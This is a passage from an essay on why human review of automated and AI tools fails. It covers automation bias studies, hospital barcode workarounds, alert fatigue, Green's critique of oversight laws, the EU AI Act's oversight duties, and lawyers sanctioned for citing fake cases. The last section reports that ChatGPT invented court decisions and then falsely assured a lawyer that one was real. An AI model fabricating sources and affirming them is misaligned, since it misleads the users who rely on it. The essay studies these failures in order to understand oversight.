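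Someone who defends checking less can accept all of this. The operator with the gauge looks at it less often as faults become rarer, but she never stops looking. By the same standard, a nurse who compares one draft in ten with the record may be acting sensibly, at least for routine messages. A nurse who compares none is much harder to defend, unless someone else is sure to notice when the tool gets worse.

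### When the loss falls on someone else

So far, the user has borne the consequences of her own mistakes. At the clinic, the nurse spends the five minutes checking, but the patient suffers most of the harm if she misses an error. Suppose an uncaught error still wastes 80 minutes in all, but only 20 of them are the nurse's, spent apologizing by phone and correcting the record. Checking then saves her time only if the error rate is above 25%, but it saves time overall if the rate is above 6.25%.

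Between those two rates, she saves time by skipping the check, but the patient loses more than she saves. Spot checks don't solve this problem. Even if they show her that the error rate has risen to 15%, she still has no selfish reason to check every draft, because she loses only three minutes on average by skipping a check that takes five.

Most nurses are not that selfish. They care about their patients and could lose their licence over a serious mistake, and both increase the loss they consider when deciding how much to check. Spending five minutes checking one patient's draft can also keep another patient waiting, and a nurse who ignored that delay would check too much.

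Still, a reviewer who bears only part of the loss from an error will tend to check too little, and harm to a patient is hard to measure in minutes. If an uncaught error did as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes of work, a five-minute check would be worthwhile whenever more than one reply in 2,000 contained an error. The view can therefore justify very little skimming of replies about medicines, however accurate the tool has been so far.

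### What happens when correcting takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 annotators that Bengio and colleagues use as their main example of automation bias. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

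The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. They scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

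Participants who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, as the cost-benefit view predicts. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68%, against 66% for the others), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics.

Accuracy is a poor guide to harm here because a needless correction lowers it as much as a missed error does. At the clinic, a nurse who rewrites a good sentence wastes a minute, while one who sends the wrong dose may injure someone. A form that discourages both needless and necessary corrections could therefore be dangerous even if accuracy stayed the same.

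Participants may also not have been saving effort on *checking*. The extra work came after they had decided that a figure was wrong, and by then they would often have found the right one in the table. Some may have had only a vague suspicion and dropped it when they could not name a better figure, which would explain why they made fewer needless corrections as well as fewer useful ones.

Whether the first three figures were right had no meaningful effect on how participants treated the other seven, which also fits the worked example badly. A user who started from Beta(1,9) and recognised whether each of the three was right would estimate the error rate at about 8% if all were correct and 31% if all were wrong, so she should be much more suspicious of the remaining tables in the second case. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three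 examples could not shift, or may have judged each table afresh. Participants may also have missed some of the early errors.

Attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictor of performance that the researchers found. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about their views on AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But the researchers had this information for fewer than half of the participants. They also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

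Scepticism was also unusually useful in this task, because most of the scored figures were wrong. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, a sceptical reviewer would have far fewer errors to catch and far more correct output to reject by mistake. On the cost-benefit view, a sceptic can be someone with a higher estimate of *p*. But if her estimate comes from her general opinion of AI and doesn't change after a run of good or bad output, she isn't learning from the tool's record in the way this view requires.

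The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, which seems to conflict with the maze experiment, but the incentives differed. Participants in the maze experiment earned 50 cents for every correct answer, and each also experienced the lower rate. In the emissions task, only one in ten participants would get a bonus, however well they all did. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that £0.75 may have been too little or seemed out of reach.

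They also suggest that participants were already doing their best and that some of the tables were too difficult. The pattern of errors supports this. Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A larger bonus might have persuaded more people to read the rules, but it would not have helped anyone who read them and still didn't understand.

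## The view that workarounds repair tools that do not fit the work

People who study hospitals and other organisations often look first at the procedure rather than at the person who departs from it. Designers write procedures that assume enough staff, charged batteries and patients who are awake. When the actual work differs, staff use workarounds to get it done. On this view, the clinic nurse used the reminder folder because the review screen required the same steps for a question about parking as for one about a blood thinner, not out of carelessness.

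Safety researchers call the two versions *work-as-imagined* and *work-as-done*. A manager who knows only the first will treat every departure as misconduct and learn nothing about the tool from it. But staff can also use the distinction to describe any shortcut as a repair, so the view depends on evidence that the obstacles are real.

### Fixing the problem and moving on

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, but still counted 194 failures, or about one every hour and a quarter. Only 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicines for a whole shift. In the other 166, which they call problems, a nurse could not do a task because something was missing, broken or in the way.

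For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift, so she took some from another unit and brought back extra for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and the people who stocked the shelves didn't learn that they had sent too little. Tucker and Edmondson counted a response as doing more if the nurse merely drew attention to the problem, and only 7% of responses met that standard.

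The nurses worked hard. Nine of the ten whom the researchers watched for an entire shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. But their hospitals valued people who coped alone, and staffed the wards too thinly for anyone to trace the causes of problems. Managers were often away from the wards, and most of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with disruptions themselves. Most enjoyed doing so. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially skilled at it, so a ward's faults may be hidden most effectively by the nurses who know them best.

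Quick fixes also help problems persist. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have removed, which left them less time to report any. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, from the medication safety organisation ISMP, describes an earlier account of such research by Tucker and colleagues, in which the hospital only once changed its system to stop a problem from recurring.

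In *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) drew on about 300 articles to produce a more general account. He defines a workaround as a change that people make to an existing way of working to get past what they see as an obstacle to a goal. The obstacle can be a broken machine, a rule or a manager's expectation. Someone notices the need for a workaround, thinks of several, picks one, carries it out and then lives with the consequences.

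Some of his examples are plainly repairs. One company's software could not issue a purchase order for zero dollars, so staff entered a price of five dollars whenever a supplier offered something free. Engineers elsewhere knew that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid, so they entered figures for cold pipes instead. Their trick gave better answers than the official method, but it would have started to give wrong ones if the vendor had corrected the software without telling them.

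Other examples are harder to defend, such as a technician who records his own mistake as the customer's. Alter traces workarounds to two sources, obstacles in the work and conflicts between the goals of staff and employer, and only workarounds that respond to obstacles fit the idea of repair. His definition is broad enough to include *shadow AI* (AI tools that staff use for work without their organisation's approval) and *auto-approval* (a setting that lets an AI agent act without asking its user). Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, warn that researchers have applied the word "workaround" to such different behaviour that some of their theoretical conclusions may not hold. For example, the word may be used both for a nurse who cannot scan a torn barcode and for one who skips scanning an intact barcode to save effort.

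### Fifteen ways round a barcode scanner

Hospitals put barcodes on patients' wristbands and on packets of medicine. Before giving a dose, a nurse scans both, and a computer sounds an alarm or shows a warning if they don't match the doctor's order. Hospitals want this check because a mistake at the bedside is more likely to reach the patient than one made earlier, when a pharmacist or nurse may still catch it.

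Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff used the scanners at American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They doubted that any single method would uncover behaviour this sensitive, so they combined five. They watched and shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff and managers, and sat in on meetings about the scanners. They also took part in one hospital's exercise to list what could go wrong when staff gave medicines, and analysed a month of computer logs from four hospitals. They checked each apparent workaround against hospital policy to confirm that it was one.

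They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the wristband, or by confirming a colleague's high-risk dose without looking at it. In one, staff recorded a dose before the patient had taken it. In the remaining seven, staff did something the procedure did not allow. They printed spare copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs and carts, or wore them on their belts. They scanned one packet several times instead of each packet once, and they muted alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

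Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 probable causes of the workarounds, of which 12 were organisational and 11 technological. The rest came from the task, the patient or the building. The 31 causes included wristbands that patients had chewed, dead batteries, and barcodes on some packets that were covered by labels reminding nurses to scan them. A pharmacy might send a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so a nurse at the bedside could not see a warning on the screen in the corridor.

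In the month of logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses, and on 4.2% of the occasions when they gave a patient medicine. More than three quarters of the overridden doses were logged only as some kind of failure to scan. Koppel and colleagues point out that the logs contain the staff's own explanations and do not measure how common each cause was. A nurse in a hurry can also report that a barcode would not scan, so the logs support the repair view less strongly than they seem to.

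The spare barcodes show how a workaround can defeat a check while appearing to satisfy it. Suppose a nurse keeps copies of the barcodes for Mr Allen and Mr Ahmed at her desk. She scans Mr Allen's copy and his tablets, the computer confirms that they match, and she takes the tablets into Mr Ahmed's room by mistake. The log shows a correct identification, although nobody has checked that the tablets are for the man in the bed.

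Not every workaround began with faulty equipment. Some staff relied on the scanner's alarm and stopped reading the label, which is automation bias. Koppel and colleagues list a false sense of security among the causes of workarounds. The scanners were also worth using properly, since over a later year at the four hospitals, 23,828 warnings, or about 65 a day, apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient.

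The study did not measure errors or harm, so it does not show which of the 15 workarounds were dangerous. It probably missed some workarounds too, because the nurses knew researchers were watching, and because a hospital may have adopted an old workaround as its "best practice". The equipment has improved since then, but a recent review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists poor connections and unusable barcodes among the problems.

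Workload matters as well as equipment. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals. The odds that a dose involved a workaround were 5.6 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each as when they had five or fewer. If nurses on the lighter shifts used workarounds for half their doses, for example, those on the heavier shifts would have used them for about 85%. Busy wards may differ in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain by individual carelessness.

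### What staff admit to

Australian nurses were less comfortable with their workarounds than the word "repair" implies. Debono and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed 91 shifts on six wards at two hospitals, and held 46 interviews and seven focus groups. The fieldwork appears much older than the article, since it was part of a doctoral project and Debono's thesis dates from 2014. They mapped each hospital's official steps for giving medicines, then followed nurses on their rounds and asked about any departures from those steps.

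Some departures were choices between two risks. A nurse who took her computer cart into the room of a patient with a resistant infection could spread the infection, but if she left it at the door, she could not check each medicine against the screen at the bedside. Some nurses left the cart outside and had a colleague read the order aloud from the doorway, or copied the details onto paper. Debono and colleagues call these *secondary workarounds* because they deal with a problem that the first workaround created. The nurses who used them understood what the bedside check was for and tried to replace it.

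Others used workarounds to look punctual. At one hospital, an alert for overdue medicines appeared beside the patient's name, where colleagues could easily see whose patient it was. Nurses there took it as a sign of personal failure. At the other, it appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses mostly treated it as a reminder. Some nurses gave medicines early and signed for them at the scheduled time. A manager relying on those records would conclude that the schedule was realistic.

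Many nurses lowered their voices when talking about workarounds. One denied in an interview ever using them, though the researchers had seen the nurse do so, and then agreed in a focus group that they were a normal part of the job. Nurses suspected that managers quietly expected them to break certain rules but would not defend them if a patient came to harm. This reluctance to speak openly suggests that interviews alone will underestimate how often people use workarounds.

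Interviews are better at bringing out reasons. Eileen Doctor, Jasmin Hennrich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people at three German hospitals and one American one for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, and sorted the reasons for workarounds into 18 types. Staff shared logins because there were too few workstations. One system coloured a dangerous blood result red but notified nobody, so laboratory staff telephoned the ward. The indirect causes included tight budgets, documentation rules and software companies with too little competition to need to improve. Doctor and colleagues think these create the conditions for the immediate causes, though they did not test the links statistically.

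One of their interviewees deliberately left details out of patients' histories in the emergency notes, knowing that colleagues would document everything again after admission. This saves time as long as the colleagues are thorough. If they also leave out details because they assume the first doctor was careful, the hospital has two incomplete histories.

### Why clinicians dismiss most warnings

The barcode scanners beeped for most functions, and nurses could confuse a beep that confirmed a scan with one that warned of a mistake. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to disregard warnings after too many that did not matter. Researchers have studied it most closely in prescribing software, which interrupts doctors with warnings, such as that a patient may be allergic to a drug or that a dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. In a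 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

A high override rate does not prove carelessness. A patient's record may list an allergy to codeine because it once upset her stomach, and a doctor who has already discussed this with her is right to dismiss the warning. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 53% of them. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. In a later study of inpatients, the same group found that clinicians overrode 73% of the alerts for allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all alert types in that study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

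The results are more worrying when broken down by type of warning. In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode allergy warnings, which were usually worthless, about as often as kidney warnings, which were usually right (77% and 78%). The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones, so clinicians wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy warnings and 69% of all kidney warnings.

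This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check less after weighing the benefits of checking against its drawbacks, since someone who did that well would have told the two kinds apart. *Habituation*, a weaker response to a signal after many repetitions, explains it more easily. But Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not weaken over time. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them per patient, and when more of them were repeats. Designers control both factors, so the finding fits the view that the tool is at fault.

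The obvious repair is to switch off the warnings that clinicians nearly always have good reason to ignore. This should make the remaining ones easier to take seriously, but it would also remove some warnings that clinicians should heed. Reviewers judged 8% of the allergy overrides inappropriate, and some clinicians who heeded an allergy warning presumably needed it.

### How one person's shortcut becomes everyone's

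Two colleagues at the clinic copied the nurse who used the reminder folder. Doctor et al. suggest that people who share a frustration with a system swap workarounds, which come to seem legitimate with repeated sharing. In the Australian study, pool nurses, who moved between wards, adopted each ward's practices. Some wards disapproved of workarounds, though other nurses remarked that staff there missed their breaks and went home late. One nurse felt respected when a colleague signed as a witness without watching her give the medicine. Such courtesy would make it awkward for the next colleague to insist on watching.

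Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures behind such changes in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation as working inside three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its staff an unacceptable workload if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers seek efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both efforts tend to move the work towards the third boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is.

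One of Rasmussen's cases was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain had no indicator on the bridge for the doors and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. The company wanted quick departures. Rasmussen argued that people in different parts of such an operation each make adjustments that are sensible locally, without seeing that others are using up the same margin of safety.

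The sociologist Diane Vaughan was more interested in how people come to believe they are still safe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but on some early flights it did. Engineers investigated, calculated that enough of each ring would survive, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers extended the same reasoning to it. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in unusually cold weather, but managers rejected the advice. The seals failed and the seven astronauts died.

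Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from a rule because nothing has gone wrong. In the case she studied, the rings departed from what the engineers expected, while the people involved largely followed NASA's procedures and documented their reasoning. Safety staff have since applied the term to much less formal behaviour, such as skipping a bedside scan. A ward has even less protection than NASA had, because nobody there records why earlier unscanned doses seemed safe.

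Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied what happens when groups drift from written procedures separately. *Friendly Fire* (2000) concerns two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Under the written plan, fighters were to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had long entered first, and inside the zone they kept using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for flights outside it. The fighter pilots believed no friendly aircraft were ahead of them, and the crew of a radar plane that had tracked the helicopters did not intervene.

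Snook called the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure *practical drift*. Each group's habits worked on ordinary days, when the groups did not depend closely on one another. The habits became lethal when one group acted as if another were still following the written procedure. Something similar could happen at the clinic. If a manager believed that every clinical reply went through the review screen, she might decide that a pharmacist no longer needed to check replies about medicines. Replies in the reminder folder would then go out with no check.

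### The safeguard that the user cannot see

Safety and compliance staff draw a different lesson from this evidence. They accept that a workaround may solve the user's immediate problem, but say it may also remove a safeguard whose purpose the user doesn't know. Alter similarly says that workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when people do not understand the reason for the existing routine. Suppose the clinic's review screen also recorded how much nurses changed each draft, and a safety officer watched those figures for signs that the model had got worse. The nurse who used the reminder folder would not have known that she was removing evidence from the officer's record.

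Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, listed barcode workarounds among its ten main concerns for 2024 and warned that they could be deadly. In a 2017 study of Dutch hospitals, van der Veen and colleagues found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. The study was observational, so chaotic shifts might have caused both the workarounds and the errors. Outside hospitals, *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) notes that researchers also mostly associate workarounds with worse performance, and that few have reported improvements.

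Whether a workaround helps patients seems to depend on why staff use it. Debono and colleagues cite work by Tucker and colleagues (2020) suggesting that patients can do better when staff use workarounds to get past a failure in the hospital's operations, and that outcomes are worse when staff use them to avoid a process. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes incident reports in which similar workarounds helped one patient and endangered another. Defending or condemning all workarounds is therefore a mistake.

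Compliance staff have a stronger case when they object to the secrecy. A nurse who finds a barcode missing has to depart from the procedure, but she can decide whether to tell the pharmacy. If she doesn't, the next nurse will have the same problem, and the pharmacy will believe its labels are fine. Similarly, if the clinic's nurses quietly avoid the review screen, the vendor will not learn that it is too slow for simple replies. The defense of workarounds as feedback about a badly designed tool therefore depends on somebody passing the feedback on, which happened for only 7% of the problems Tucker and Edmondson saw.

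Staff have reasons to keep quiet about workarounds, though, and stricter enforcement would give them more. Koppel and colleagues doubt that repeating or adding rules will reduce workarounds, and say that following a policy should nearly always be easier than working around it. Debono and colleagues propose sorting policies into those staff may work around when it helps the patient, those they may work around with a senior colleague's guidance, and those they must always follow. They did not test the idea. Sorting policies this way would at least make someone explain what each rule protects, and it would let nurses admit to some workarounds without risking their jobs.

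The repair view explains the reminder folder better than it explains the nurses' skimming. Alter does not count lapses of attention as workarounds, because people do not make them in pursuit of a goal. The review screen didn't stop anyone from opening a patient's record. The nurses also managed to check every draft in the first month, which suggests they had enough time. If they hadn't, skimming might have been their way of coping, and the clinic could have fixed it by hiring staff or sending fewer drafts.

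## The view that human review is not a reliable safeguard

Under all three explanations so far, human review could be repaired. The clinic could give its nurses fewer distractions, better information about error rates or a screen that suits the work. Some researchers who study law and technology doubt that such repairs would be enough. They argue that lawmakers and managers assumed, without testing it, that a person could catch a system's errors. In their view, poor systems come into use as a result, and the people meant to watch them get the blame.

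### What 41 oversight policies assume

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents on how people should oversee the algorithms governments use. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by how much the person overseeing the algorithm is expected to do.

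Twenty of the policies Green examines restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are serious. Green objects that in the most disputed uses, such as bail and child protection, a person already makes the final decision, so the restriction has no effect. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by employing someone to approve whatever the computer proposes.

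Fourteen documents stress the decision-maker's discretion. For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own judgment. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show a judge scores that may not change any.

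The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines it precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them. The reviewer must understand how the system works, be able to overrule it, and weigh all the relevant information rather than rely on its output.

He argues that research gives little support to any of the three. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled risk scores to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust wrong advice more. People who try to weigh everything still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

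Some of this evidence does not fully support Green's conclusion. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice may know something the tool doesn't, or may be less willing to risk a new crime, so frequent overrides do not prove bad judgment. The racial disparity is much harder to excuse. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues were more accurate on average with the AI than without it, even though it sometimes misled them.

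People can therefore catch some errors, and Green's argument is strongest for decisions that depend on their catching nearly all of them. Suppose the clinic will tolerate one dangerous reply in 1,000, and the drafting tool makes a dangerous error in one draft in 200. If the nurses caught 90% of these errors, one reply in 2,000 would be dangerous, and the clinic could buy the tool. If they catch only 40%, the figure is about one in 333, three times the limit. The review still reduces the number of errors that reach patients, but the clinic would not have bought the tool if it had known the true catch rate.

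Green argues that human review also creates a false sense of security, a flaw separate from the reviewers' limitations. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

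### Making the institution justify the system

Green proposes that an agency be required to justify a system in writing before using it, and that the public or an elected body then approve or reject it. He would prohibit some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, but he does not want to ban all algorithms or remove people from these decisions.

For the remaining decisions, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. When a decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could largely decide, and too much human involvement might make the decision worse. When a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved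 their decisions.

These tests would have to study people and the algorithm together. Developers would first study laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then the professionals who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before deployment. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

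Testing before adoption can miss problems that develop later. At the clinic, a trial in the first month would have found the nurses' review excellent, because they had not yet begun to skim and the vendor had not yet replaced the model. Green's scheme would catch these problems only if later monitoring measured how many errors the nurses found, rather than just how often they overrode the tool.

His proposal also relies on another set of human reviewers. Councillors who have approved 30 reports without incident may read the next one no more closely than the nurses read their drafts. They do have the advantage of deciding only once per system and can take weeks to do it, while a nurse decides 50 times a week with patients waiting.

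### Blame for the nearest person

Green's account of who gets blamed draws on Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, and that this protects the technology's reputation. She calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

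One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators listed several causes, including the design of the system's feedback, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

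Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a television show when the crash happened. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber.

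Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it. This suggests that people are most easily blamed when they seem to have had a chance to step in. Making someone a reviewer creates that appearance, whether or not they can actually step in.

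Elish chose a few famous accidents, so we cannot use her work to estimate how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. Still, her idea helps separate two errors at the clinic. A nurse who approves the reply about ibuprofen fairly bears some of the blame, because she could have opened the record and seen the blood thinner. She has much less chance of noticing that a draft from the vendor's new model leaves out a question about a cough, but the tick beside her name looks the same in both cases.

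### What European law asks for

The EU's lawmakers wrote the AI Act with over-reliance in mind, and the case for their approach is stronger than a summary of Green might suggest. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

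Under the article, oversight is also meant to be one safeguard among several, particularly for risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have been met. For remote biometric identification, where a system recognises people by features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

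Article 26, in the European Commission's earlier text, requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

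This partly answers Elish by placing the duty on the employer. If a hospital gave a nurse 400 drafts a shift and ten seconds for each, it would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support. But the article sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner writing for the privacy association IAPP complains that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

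Teaching the students in Skitka's experiment about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omissions, which gives some support to the AI Act's duty to promote awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

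The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions, so regulators had to say how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. Green quotes 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that required oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator added in 2020 that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it.

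Both regulators also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test of whether human review is meaningful. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer reverses those 20 and agrees with the other 980. A careless reviewer who reverses 100 at random will correct about two errors and introduce about 98 new ones. The careless reviewer disagrees with the system five times as often, so their review would look more meaningful by this test.

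The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as some medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes compliance difficulties to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also softened a duty that already applied to all deployers, who must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI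 but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Even then, these duties will cover only high-risk systems, so many office tools will be exempt. The IAPP article contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or routes insurance claims. The clinic's drafting tool might or might not count as high-risk, depending on whether its maker intends it to give medical advice or only to help with correspondence.

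### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts offer a better test of a duty to review, because the duty there is old and each lawyer accepts it by signing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Since 2023, lawyers have repeatedly signed filings that cite nonexistent court decisions generated by a language model.

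In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. He was not admitted to the New York federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and obvious mistakes but did not look up the cases, several of which did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and the court demanded copies, the two men submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to the judges named on the fake opinions. He objected especially that they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

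Penalties have since become harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at a large firm added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them, and two colleagues whose names were on the filings did not check them either. A federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that fines had not deterred other lawyers. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had recorded more than 500 decisions about invented material in court filings around the world in his public database before the end of 2025.

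These lawyers are poor examples of a moral crumple zone. A search for a case name in a legal database, which takes about two minutes, could have shown LoDuca the problem. The cost-benefit rule would also have justified the search. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, a $5,000 fine equals 1,000 minutes of work, so a two-minute check is worthwhile if more than one citation in 500 is fake and the court is sure to notice. Schwartz told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, so his estimate of the error rate was close to zero. LoDuca relied on a colleague he had known for decades. A duty to check had little effect on either man because neither suspected there was anything to find.

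The growing count does not show that the duty has no effect. The database lists failures that someone caught, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and each was half as likely to cite a fake case, the number of fake cases would still rise fivefold. Many entries also concern people who represented themselves and had no law licence at risk.

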